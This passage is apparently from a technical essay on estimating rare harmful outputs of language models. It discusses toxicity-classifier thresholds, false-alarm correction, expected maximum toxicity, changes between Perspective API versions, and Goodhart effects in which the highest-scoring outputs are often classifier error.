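Zhou's final conclusion was that no pair of models differed in tail index by the study's standards. This conclusion rests on one pair, because only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had means and worst tenths similar enough to compare. At the 99th percentile, their tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Zhou therefore reports detecting no difference of at least 0.10 between these two models, but does not claim that none exists.

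Even that claim comes from a weak test. Zhou chose the 99th percentile after seeing the data, because it was the only threshold at which all four curves fitted. It leaves about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the 500 the rules require. By the formula above, a test with 300 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. The stability rule can't be fully applied there either, because it involves a threshold two percentiles higher, which would be above 100. However, no pair passed all the rules at any of the five thresholds, so the verdict doesn't depend on this choice alone.

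The second scorer, which is based on improbable words, could not be compared because none of its curves fitted. So in real data, Zhou's rules have rejected several false findings but have not yet confirmed a true one.

The same noise affects a forecaster who wants to predict the highest score rather than compare models. With 300 exceedances and a tail index near zero, the 95% interval for the index is about ±0.11, and the worked example's forecast was very sensitive to the index. Zhou recommends reporting the tail index across a range of thresholds instead of at one. Reporting the forecast the same way would show how much it depends on the choice of threshold.

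### Where 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 come from

Researchers often borrow decision thresholds from other uses of a classifier. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced the prompts that Zhou used, counts a text as toxic if Perspective scores it above 0.5. The paper's reason is that Jigsaw calibrated the scores with isotonic regression, so they can be read as probabilities. A text above 0.5 would then be more likely toxic than not.

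That reading depends on the population Jigsaw used. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic. When half the texts are toxic, a calibrated score of 0.5 is equally common among toxic and harmless texts, so it is no evidence either way. In deployment, where harm is much rarer, an output that scores 0.5 is therefore no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random.

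The threshold of 0.7 comes from advice to social scientists. Jigsaw's documentation for Perspective, as copied in ModsysML's *Google*, a page of notes for developers, suggests that researchers who study harassment try 0.7 or 0.9. It recommends 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering training data, because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. The maintainers of Detoxify, a different classifier, suggested 0.7 after a user on GitHub mentioned Perspective's 0.7 for social scientists and asked whether a similar threshold would work. They added that the right value depends on the tolerance for each kind of error.

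The 0.8 threshold comes from comment moderation. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to software for news sites, gives it as the default. A reader whose comment scores above 0.8 gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it, and if the new version also scores above the threshold, it goes to a moderator. Vidgen and colleagues also say that Perspective recommends 0.8. For moderators, the best threshold depends partly on how many comments they have time to read. In an example from the documentation that ModsysML copied, a site with few moderators holds back only comments that score 0.9 or more.

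*The Constant in HATE* (2024) uses a threshold of 0.75 and attributes it to Perspective's documentation. Some researchers choose a threshold by checking it against human labels, which is better than following custom. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) tuned its threshold on 3,000 randomly chosen tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (2023) tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 and chose 0.6, which agreed with 95% of the hand labels. But agreement is a poor guide when harm is very rare. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.999% of the time.

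The choice of threshold can change a result substantially. When the threshold fell from 0.8 to 0.7, one election candidate's count of toxic tweets rose from two to ten. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that researchers often didn't report their threshold. Even if the threshold stays fixed, a change to the classifier can change which texts count as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier study that rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with a newer version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed.

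### Mostly false alarms

None of these thresholds was meant for outputs in which harm is extremely rare. Let π be the base rate, t the detection rate (the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags) and f the false-positive rate (the share of harmless outputs that it flags). The share of flagged outputs that are harmful is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Suppose one output in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier detects 90% of harmful outputs with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Ten million outputs include 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier flags 90. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless outputs. Only 90 of the about 10,090 flagged outputs, or 0.9%, are harmful. For half of them to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to be about 9 in a million.

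A tail fit doesn't correct for false positives. Even a perfect forecast of how many outputs will score above the decision threshold would be 10,090 in ten million, about 100 times the number of harmful outputs.

### Subtracting the false alarms

If the forecaster knows both error rates, simple algebra recovers the base rate. The share of outputs that the classifier flags is p = πt + (1 − π)f, and solving for π gives

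π = (p − f) / (t − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judges, with a confidence interval, because an imperfect judge's raw rate is generally biased. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the judge does better than guessing (t > f).

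In the example, p is 0.1009%, and using the correct error rates gives the true base rate of 1 in 100,000. The table shows how the estimate changes if the assumed false-positive rate is off by a tenth.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected base rate, per 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 12.1 |
| 0.10% (correct) | 1.0 |
| 0.11% | −10.1 |

A 10% error in f makes the estimate either about twelve times the true rate or negative, which is impossible, depending on the direction of the error. Nearly all of p consists of false alarms, so the correction subtracts two almost equal numbers.

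For the standard error of f to be a tenth of f, the forecaster needs about 100 false alarms, and so about 100,000 labelled harmless texts. For the standard error of the corrected base rate to be half the base rate, the standard error of f would have to be about 0.45% of f, which takes about 49 million labelled harmless texts. Labelling 400,000 random outputs would give the same precision without a classifier, since the expected number of harmful outputs would be about four, with a standard error of two.

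Researchers who applied the correction to judges have had problems with it at much higher base rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, an error rate was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected estimates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero whenever the flagged share is below the judge's false-positive rate of 3.2%. This avoids negative percentages, but a zero produced this way is not evidence that the true rate is zero.

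If the classifier flags nothing, p = 0 and the correction formula gives zero or less, whatever the detection rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a deployed transaction agent in which the judge flagged no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23.

The correction also assumes that the error rates were measured on the same kind of text as the text being scored. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied the effect of measuring a judge's error rates on one language model's answers and reusing them for another's. The denominator t − f, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates right from wrong answers. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Sharing error rates across the two models could make the corrected estimate favour the less accurate model with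 high confidence. In simulations with a large gap in J, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one.

Fiedler recommends checking J before trusting a corrected estimate. This is sensible, but a high J isn't enough when harm is rare. The classifier in the example has a J of 0.899, far better than those judges, and a 10% error in f still ruins the estimate. To compare two models, a forecaster would need an accurate f for each, because a model that writes more violent fiction, for instance, may trigger more false alarms without being more harmful.

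### Comparing detectors at very low false-positive rates

When harm is rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier's usefulness. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares detectors by how many toxic prompts each one catches at a fixed, low false-positive rate. The paper's own detector, MULI, applies a logistic regression to the logits that a language model assigns to possible first tokens of its reply, because words such as "Sorry" become more likely after a toxic prompt. The table gives the percentage of toxic prompts detected in ToxicChat, a set of prompts from chatbot users.

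| False-positive rate | Llama Guard | OpenAI Moderation | MULI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.9 | 86.2 | 98.3 |
| 1% | 49.7 | 39.0 | 81.2 |
| 0.1% | 5.3 | 6.1 | 42.5 |

Llama Guard and OpenAI's service were both about 95% accurate, and MULI was 97.7% accurate. These accuracies are close, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, MULI's detection rate was seven times as high as the others'. High accuracy was easy to achieve on this dataset, because a detector that flagged nothing would have been right 92.9% of the time.

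The table also shows that a higher threshold makes MULI's flags more trustworthy but not Llama Guard's. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, about 0.05% of the prompts that Llama Guard flagged would be toxic, whether the false-positive rate was 1% or 0.1%. The stricter threshold removed nine-tenths of the false alarms but also nine-tenths of the toxic prompts it had caught. For MULI, the share would rise from 0.08% to 0.42%. A forecaster who relies on the highest scores needs a classifier whose flags become more trustworthy as the threshold rises, and can't identify one from its accuracy.

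The results at a 0.1% false-positive rate are imprecise. The test included 4,721 harmless prompts, so the threshold depends on the four or five highest-scoring ones, and a few wrong labels among them could move it. At that rate, the number of toxic prompts caught by Llama Guard and by OpenAI's service differed by only three. MULI also had the advantage of training on prompts from the same collection. When Hu and colleagues trained it on another collection instead, its detection rate on ToxicChat fell to 33.4%, still far above the other two. On that other collection, OpenAI's service did almost as well as MULI (63.7% against 66.9% at 0.1%), so a detector's performance at low false-positive rates can depend heavily on the dataset.

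All of these detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. At the example's false alarm rate of 9 in a million, testing any detector would take more than 100,000 harmless texts to produce one false alarm on average.

### When missed harm must be almost nil

A developer who worries more about missed harm than about false alarms might want to release outputs without human review only if harmful ones almost never get through. Suppose the developer has N labelled harmful texts and sets the decision threshold at their lowest score. The next harmful text then has a 1/(N + 1) chance of scoring below the threshold, which is about 1% when N is 100. Methods that use only the ranks of the scores can't guarantee a much lower miss rate unless they flag everything.

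Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, proposed using extreme value theory to set the threshold beyond the last labelled example. Applied to a harm classifier, their method would fit a tail to the lowest scores of the harmful texts and then lower the threshold by an extra margin. It first tests whether harmless texts reach significantly lower scores than harmful ones, because otherwise no useful threshold exists. It then takes about the √N lowest-scoring harmful texts and calculates β, their average distance below the next-lowest score. If the tail looks exponential, the margin is

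β · log(√N · log √N).

For 100 harmful texts, the margin is 3.14β. If the lowest-scoring text has a logit of −2.0 and β is 0.5, the threshold moves from a logit of −2.0 to −3.57, or from a score of 0.12 to 0.03. This makes a miss 23 times less likely if the tail is exactly exponential and β is accurate. If the tail appears to have an end, the threshold is set at an estimate of that end instead.

Under the method's theorem, the miss rate is at most a constant times a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/N, with a probability that the user can choose. The theorem assumes that the tail isn't heavy, that the generalized Pareto approximation improves quickly as the threshold moves outward, and that the margin is estimated well enough. The second assumption fails for some common distributions, including the lognormal. The theorem also can't be used to calculate a bound for a particular N, because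 it doesn't specify the shrinking quantity. The constant is about 22 for a 5% chance of failure in that part of the bound. Gruffaz and colleagues treat the theory as motivation for the method, not as a precise target.

They tested it on credit card fraud, corruption among Brazilian officials and two sets of cancer-screening data, but not on text. In the smaller cancer dataset, with 117 patients, one version missed an average of 0.3 aggressive cancers per test set and spared 7.4 other patients a biopsy. Thresholds without the margin missed 1.6 and spared 12.6. In the corruption data, the same version missed an average of 0.1 of about 86 corrupt officials per test set, but it cleared only about 860 of the 60,500 others, a false-positive rate of almost 99%.

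That version sets separate thresholds on several features of each case. Another version sets a threshold on a single score, which is closer to what a harm classifier produces. It ranked first on credit card fraud when the margin was small, but last on the 117 patients when the margin was large, clearing fewer than one patient per test set.

Two of the limitations that Gruffaz and colleagues list are serious for harmful text. A single mislabelled example can set the threshold, and annotators often disagree about toxic text. The method also assumes that the positive cases' scores form a single cluster, but threats and calm instructions for making a poison may form two. If most of the labelled examples are threats, the fitted tail describes low-scoring threats and can't be used to estimate how low the instructions will score.

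To count rare harm, a forecaster instead needs a threshold that harmless outputs almost never pass. This threshold can also be set by fitting a tail, in this case the upper tail of the harmless texts' scores. Gruffaz and colleagues mention earlier research that used extreme value theory to set thresholds for medical tests. With an exponential tail and the worked example's σ of 0.87, reducing the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.001% means raising the threshold by 0.87 · log 100, or 4.0 logits. The forecaster would have to trust the fitted tail over that whole distance, and would miss every harmful output that scores below the new threshold.

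## What does expected maximum toxicity measure?

Expected maximum toxicity summarizes a language model's highest classifier scores without fitting a curve to them. *RealToxicityPrompts* introduced the measure in 2020, and researchers still use it to compare language models and methods for making them less toxic.

Each prompt is the first half of a sentence from the web. The language model writes k = 25 continuations of it, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them. The measure is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all the prompts in the set P:

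EMT = (1/|P|) · Σ_p max(s_(p,1), …, s_(p,25)).

A companion measure, the toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. If each continuation of a prompt has a probability q of scoring that high, the chance that at least one of the 25 does is 1 − (1 − q)^25. When q is 3%, that chance is 53%.

The table shows the original results for the smallest version of GPT-2.

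| Prompts | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Non-toxic | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Toxic | 0.75 | 0.88 |

GPT-3, which was more than a thousand times larger, had almost the same expected maximum toxicity (0.52 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones). These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because both models continued web text and had no training to avoid abuse.

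GPT-2 looks much less toxic when only one continuation is sampled per prompt. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) did this in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* and found that about 4.2% of continuations from non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. If every prompt carried that risk, the toxicity probability over 25 continuations would be 66%. The original 48% is lower partly because some prompts are much riskier than others, though Perspective also changed between the two studies.

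### Figures from 2026

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, report expected maximum toxicity for seven open models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.35 on non-toxic prompts and 0.84 on toxic ones, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.22 and 0.56. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.19 and 0.66. These scores don't show whether models have improved or worsened since GPT-2, because the prompts and the version of Perspective were different and Zhang and colleagues don't state how many continuations they sampled. They also describe the toxicity probability as an average score, which can't be right, because Llama 3.1 8B's toxicity probability on toxic prompts was 98.75% and an average score can't exceed the average maximum, which was 0.84.

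Other researchers have kept the measure but changed how they calculate it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, still sample 25 continuations, but they score them with Detoxify and use prompts about social groups. They lowered GPT2-XL's expected maximum toxicity from 0.43 to 0.20 by fine-tuning it on text from which they had removed toxic content. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, use Perspective but sample only three continuations, with so little randomness that the three are often similar.

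Some recent papers use the same collection of prompts but report other measures instead of expected maximum toxicity. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports expected toxicity and the toxicity probability, and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) reports a Detoxify toxicity score.

### What the maximum adds to a mean

Suppose one model's 25 continuations of a prompt all score 0.10, while another model produces 24 that score 0.067 and one that scores 0.90. Both means are 0.10, but the maxima are 0.10 and 0.90. The maximum shows that the second model can produce a high-scoring continuation, which a user who sends the prompt many times would eventually see.

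Average toxicity and toxicity probability can also rank real models differently. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested 62 language models on prompts in 17 languages, with ten continuations per prompt. Among the six multilingual models they compared in the languages with the most available text, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest average toxicity (0.197) but the lowest toxicity probability (0.264). A small model, bloomz-1b1, had an average of 0.176 and a toxicity probability of 0.345. GPT-3.5-Turbo's toxic continuations were probably concentrated on fewer prompts. Jain and colleagues report mainly averages because they found similar trends on all their measures, but this comparison is an exception.

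Differences in output length complicate such comparisons. Jain and colleagues let models generate up to 512 tokens, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's continuations averaged 524 characters, compared with 96 for the smallest bloomz model. They suspected that the small model's toxicity was low because its answers were short and poor. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. If that limit applied here, any abuse beyond that point in GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers did not affect its scores.

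Maxima are harder still to compare across languages, because a difference between them may come from the classifier. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that Perspective wrongly scores German text as more toxic. In an early test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

### Averaging hides the worst prompts

Expected maximum toxicity is the average over prompts of each prompt's highest toxicity score, so low scores on some prompts can offset very high scores on others. Suppose one model's highest score is 0.5 on every prompt, while another's is 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. Both have an expected maximum toxicity of 0.5, though only the second produces outputs at the top of the scale.

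The second model looks safer on toxicity probability, at 50% compared with 100% for the first, because a score of 0.5 counts as toxic. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that the original paper counts scores of 0.5 or more as toxic, but its code counts only scores above 0.5. Under the code's rule, the first model's toxicity probability would be zero.

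Saglam and Kalogerias report a less extreme case. On 1,199 difficult prompts, two ways of detoxifying a larger GPT-2 model gave average maxima of 0.159 and 0.156. About 79 prompts still produced a continuation scoring above 0.5 with the first method, and about four did with the second. The second method, their own, adjusts the model's numerical representation of the prompt until Perspective scores the continuation below 0.5, so we would expect few scores above 0.5 to remain. The method also did well when they scored its outputs with Detoxify, so it did more than exploit Perspective's errors.

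The average also depends on the choice of prompts. *RealToxicityPrompts* took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, because a random sample of online text would have contained few toxic sentences. This is a sensible way to provoke toxic outputs, but the average doesn't estimate the toxicity users would see.

For GPT-2, 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts make roughly 2.5 million scores, which contain much more information about rare outputs than their average maximum does. The researchers looked at some of the extremes separately and found 327 prompts for which every model they tested, including the detoxified ones, produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, while some innocent ones ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

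### More continuations, higher maximum

The maximum of 25 scores tends to exceed the maximum of ten even if the model stays the same. Part of the increase is real, because more attempts give the model more chances to write something toxic, and the rest comes from errors in the scores.

These errors vary from one wording to another, so they act like random noise. Suppose all of a prompt's continuations are equally toxic and should score 0.30, but the classifier's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean of the 25 scores will be about 0.30, but the highest will average about 0.50 because it comes from the continuation with the largest upward error. Averaging the highest scores over thousands of prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this overestimate of 0.20.

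The table shows how much normally distributed noise alone raises the expected maximum for different values of k. HELM is a public benchmark that had tested 37 language models when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it.

| Continuations per prompt (k) | Where researchers used it | Increase from noise, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surana and colleagues | 0 |
| 3 | Saglam and Kalogerias | 0.85 |
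| 5 | HELM | 1.16 |
| 10 | Jain and colleagues | 1.54 |
| 25 | *RealToxicityPrompts*, Shao and colleagues | 1.97 |
| 100 | GPT-2 without prompts, in *RealToxicityPrompts* | 2.51 |

Using the same k for every model doesn't remove the problem if the noise differs. If an equally toxic model had more varied wording that raised the standard deviation to 0.15, its expected maximum would be about 0.59 instead of 0.50. Real scores can't exceed 1, so noise can't raise an already high maximum as much.

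The noise is probably substantial on text written by language models. *RealToxicityPrompts* compared Perspective's scores for 100 GPT-2 outputs with the judgements of three of the paper's authors and found a correlation of 0.65. For 100 web documents, the correlation was 0.83. Some of the disagreement may come from the judges, but the classifier seems to have been less accurate on model outputs, which expected maximum toxicity is calculated from, than on web documents.

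A table in *RealToxicityPrompts* also mixes two values of k. One detoxification method, PPLM, steers the model as it generates text and took 14 seconds per continuation, so the researchers sampled ten continuations per prompt instead of 25. On toxic prompts, PPLM had a toxicity probability of 0.49, compared with 0.59 for a model given further training on non-toxic text. With 25 continuations, PPLM's figure could have been anywhere from 0.49 to 0.81, depending on how unevenly the risk was spread over prompts, so the comparison can't show which method was better.

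### From one in 25 to one in a million

For a single prompt, the expected maximum toxicity of 25 continuations is only a little above the score that one continuation in 25 (4%) exceeds. The one-in-a-million outputs that matter in deployment are far rarer.

Forecasting the scores of those outputs requires a model of how the highest score rises with the number of continuations. Suppose two language models have the same expected highest logit on a prompt, −3 among 25 continuations, which corresponds to a score of 0.05. If each model's logits have an exponential tail with scale σ, the expected highest logit rises by about 10.6σ between 25 continuations and a million. With σ = 0.3 it reaches 0.2, a score of 0.54, and with σ = 0.6 it reaches 3.4, a score of 0.97. The value at 25 continuations is the same for both models, so it can't be used to determine σ.

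A second value of k would give a rough estimate of σ. For GPT-2 without prompts, the expected maximum was 0.44 among 25 outputs and 0.65 among 100. Converting both to logits and assuming an exponential tail gives a σ of about 0.62. The same fit predicts 0.89 for 1,000 outputs, which is roughly right, since most of the five models in that experiment passed 0.9 by then. For a million outputs it predicts 0.998. The researchers could not have checked this with their data, because they estimated every value by redrawing from a pool of 10,000 outputs, and no redrawn maximum can exceed the highest score in the pool.

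The prediction would also be of little use, because almost any model would score close to 1 in a sample that large. Even at ordinary sample sizes, the upper limit of 1 narrows the differences between models. On toxic prompts, the five models without instruction training in Zhang and colleagues' study all scored between 0.81 and 0.86. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports the highest score that each of four instruction-trained models received on a set of provocative prompts, and all four scores were between 0.94 and 0.97.

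### Averaging the worst outputs instead

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. When applied to toxicity scores, it separates the two models that tied at 0.5. With one output per prompt, the worst 5% of scores average 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second. A larger sample makes this average more precise but doesn't push it up the way it pushes up a maximum.

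A tail average is still sensitive to noise because, like the maximum, it selects high scores. If all outputs were equally toxic and the errors were normally distributed, the top 4% of scores would be 2.15 standard deviations too high on average, whatever the sample size, compared with 1.97 for the maximum of 25 outputs. Selection also makes the top outputs an unreliable guide to harm, as the next section explains.

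*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) ranks models by comparing their tail averages. One model beats another outright if its tail average is better at every level, from the worst few outputs to the whole distribution. Often neither model is better at every level, so the method measures how far each pair is from meeting this condition and ranks the models by the result. A simpler version compares the models' percentiles.

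Five models each generated ten continuations for each of about 20,000 prompts, half toxic and half not. Perspective scored every continuation for toxicity and five related attributes. On the combined set of prompts, tail averages and percentiles ranked the models in the same order, with MPT 30B the least toxic and Llama 2 70B the most. The order changed when Perspective scored the prompt together with the continuation, with Falcon 40B rising from fourth place to second.

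This agreement is weak evidence about rare outputs, because the method gives weight to the whole distribution. The worst 0.01% of one model's 200,000 continuations is 20 texts, which hardly affect its rank. Tail averages made a larger difference in a separate test of how well 12 models followed instructions. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a measure of how often a model beats the others, but close to last by both tail averages and percentiles. Even there, the improvement didn't depend on looking only at the tail.

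*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* uses a simpler tail average, the mean of the 50 highest scores. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B tied on the highest score at 0.968, but their top-50 means were 0.900 and 0.894. Because this mean always covers 50 scores rather than a fixed share of them, it would rise with the number of outputs, as a maximum does.

A tail average can't replace a tail fit either. With a generalized Pareto tail, outputs above the threshold u exceed it by σ/(1 − ξ) on average, provided ξ is below 1. If the fit uses logits, a tail with σ = 1 and ξ = 0 and a tail with σ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.5 both have an average of u + 1. But one in 10,000 exceedances passes u + 9.2 in the first tail and u + 99 in the second.

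### Comparisons across versions of Perspective

All these measures depend on the scores coming from the same classifier. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving researchers version numbers. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all.

Pozzobon and colleagues did the rescoring of *RealToxicityPrompts* described in the previous section. By February 2023, 5,228 sentences scored in the top quarter of Perspective's scale, down from the original 25,000. The number of toxic prompts fell by 46% according to the paper's counts, although its text gives 49%.

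HELM was only about six months old at the time, but it had scored models as it added them, so different models could have scores from different versions of Perspective. Rescoring changed the expected maximum toxicity of 18 of the 37 models and caused 21 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 34th place to 23rd without any change in its outputs.

Research on detoxification had the same problem. The expected maximum toxicity of one method, UDDIA, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of its publication. The UDDIA paper had compared the method's new scores with old scores for competing methods, taken from an earlier paper. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than before.

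Rescoring only the continuations leaves another inconsistency, because researchers often keep the original labels that divide prompts into toxic and non-toxic. The toxic group then includes thousands of prompts that a later version of Perspective scores as mild, which makes the models look less toxic than they would with updated labels. Saglam and Kalogerias avoided the mismatch between methods by rerunning every competing method and rescoring all the outputs.

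### After Perspective closes

That remedy will no longer be available once Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. Published figures will then only record the scores that one version of the classifier returned.

Between May 22 and August 28, 2026, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, recording the time of each query in place of a version number. Their archive includes 198,231 entries from *RealToxicityPrompts* and 847,420 from *PolygloToxicityPrompts*. The *RealToxicityPrompts* count is about twice the number of prompts, which suggests that it covers the prompts and the original second halves of the sentences. It is far too small to include the roughly 2.5 million GPT-2 continuations behind the 2020 figures.

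Researchers could run another classifier on the archive's texts to estimate how its scores correspond to Perspective's. The estimate would apply to the summer 2026 version of Perspective, not the 2020 one. It also couldn't be used to convert a published average such as 0.51, because if the conversion is curved, converting each score and then averaging gives a different result from converting the average. The conversion may even change which continuation has the highest score. A fair comparison with GPT-2 would require scoring its saved continuations and the other model's with the same new classifier.

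Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparisons. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers that anyone can download and keep at a fixed version. Detoxify is one candidate, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it inherits much of Perspective's definition of toxicity. A fixed version would keep the scores from changing over time, but its errors would still raise the maximum.

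## Are the highest-scoring outputs the most harmful ones?

Selecting the highest-scoring outputs also tends to select the ones that the classifier overrates. The errors that inflate a maximum also affect a tail fit, because the ten highest-scoring outputs, which determine the fitted line, may rank that high partly because of error. How much error contributes to their ranking depends on the size and distribution of the errors, and on whether anyone has been trying to raise or lower the scores.

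### Half of a high score can be error

We can model an output's score as S = H + E, where H is the output's true harm, on the same scale as the score, and E is the classifier's error. This works better with logits than with raw scores, because errors on the raw scale have to shrink near 0 and 1. We measure all three quantities from their means and assume that H and E are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_H² and σ_E².

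If an output scores s and its harm is h, its error must be s − h. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

e^(−h²/2σ_H²) · e^(−(s − h)²/2σ_E²).

As a function of h, this is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives h/σ_H² = (s − h)/σ_E², and therefore

E[H | S = s] = s · σ_H² / (σ_H² + σ_E²).

If harm and error have equal variance, an output that scores 5 above the mean has an expected harm only 2.5 above the mean, and an expected error of 2.5. With normal distributions, a moderately large harm combined with a moderately large error is much more likely than an extreme value of either one.

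The fraction in the formula is the square of the correlation between score and harm. Perspective's correlation with human judgements of GPT-2 outputs was 0.65, which would make the fraction 0.42.

Choosing outputs by score still finds harmful ones. When harm and classifier error have equal variances, the top-scoring 1% of outputs average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in harm, compared with 2.7 if the classifier made no errors. But scores predict harm much less well within the top group. The correlation between score and harm is 0.71 over all outputs, 0.30 within the top 1% and 0.20 within the top 0.001%. A line fitted to the ten highest scores among 1,000 outputs depends on the spacing of scores within the top 1%, where differences in score account for only 9% of the variation in harm.

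Errors are unlikely to be independent of harm, since a classifier may overrate harmless swearing and underrate calm instructions. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the normal case to errors that have a covariance c with harm. The fraction becomes

(σ_H² + c) / (σ_H² + σ_E² + 2c).

Suppose harm has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 4. The fraction is 0.2 if the covariance between harm and error is zero, 0 if it is −1, and −0.25 if it is −1.5. In the last case, higher-scoring outputs are on average less harmful. This can't happen when harm varies more than the error, which is the case Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse.

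### When the error has the heavier tail

The shape of the error's distribution matters as well as its variance. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives rough rules for how selective one can be before the ranking within the selected group stops being informative. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, the rule allows selecting the top one in 50 billion. With thick-tailed errors and the same correlation, the paper advises against selecting less than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would then require a correlation of 0.99995.

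Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens in the limit. They study reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, but the theorem applies to any score that is the sum of a true value and an error. In terms of harm, it assumes that harm and error are independent and that average harm is finite. The error must also be subexponential, which means that for two independent errors E₁ and E₂,

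P(E₁ + E₂ > x) / P(E > x) → 2 as x grows.

In other words, when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them is nearly always responsible for almost all of it. Finally, harm must have a sufficiently lighter tail than error: for some p above 1, t^p · P(H > t) / P(E > t) must approach zero. Under these conditions,

E[H | H + E ≥ t] → E[H].

Outputs with extremely high scores are then no more harmful on average than outputs picked at random.

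For example, suppose harm is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1. The table shows the average harm of outputs that score above a threshold.

| Score above | Average harm |
|---|---|
| No threshold | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.02 |

Selecting outputs with higher scores finds more harmful ones at first, because moderately high scores often come from harm. But the chance that error exceeds 20 is 1 in 400, while the chance that harm does is about 1 in 500 million, so nearly all scores above 20 come from error.

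The proof writes the average harm above t as a weighted average, in which harm v has the weight f(v) · P(E > t − v), where f is the density of harm. Kwa and colleagues divide the values of v into four regions, using a distance h(t) that grows slowly with t:

- Below −h(t), harm is rarely so low, and the error would have to exceed t by even more.
- Between −h(t) and h(t), the error supplies nearly all of the score. Its tail is so flat that P(E > t − v) hardly changes across the region, so the distribution of harm keeps its shape.
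- Between h(t) and t − h(t), harm and error would both have to be fairly large, which is much rarer than one huge error.
- Above t − h(t), harm supplies nearly all of the score, which is rare because harm has the lighter tail.

Only the region around zero matters in the limit, and the average harm there approaches the overall average.

A companion theorem covers errors with a tail so light that P(E > t + 1)/P(E > t) approaches zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors. If harm also has no upper limit, the average harm of outputs that score above the threshold grows without bound as the threshold rises.

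Exponential errors fall between the two theorems, because that ratio stays constant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out a case in which harm is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Average harm stops rising once the score exceeds 1, and it stays at about 0.74 if harm and error have equal variances.

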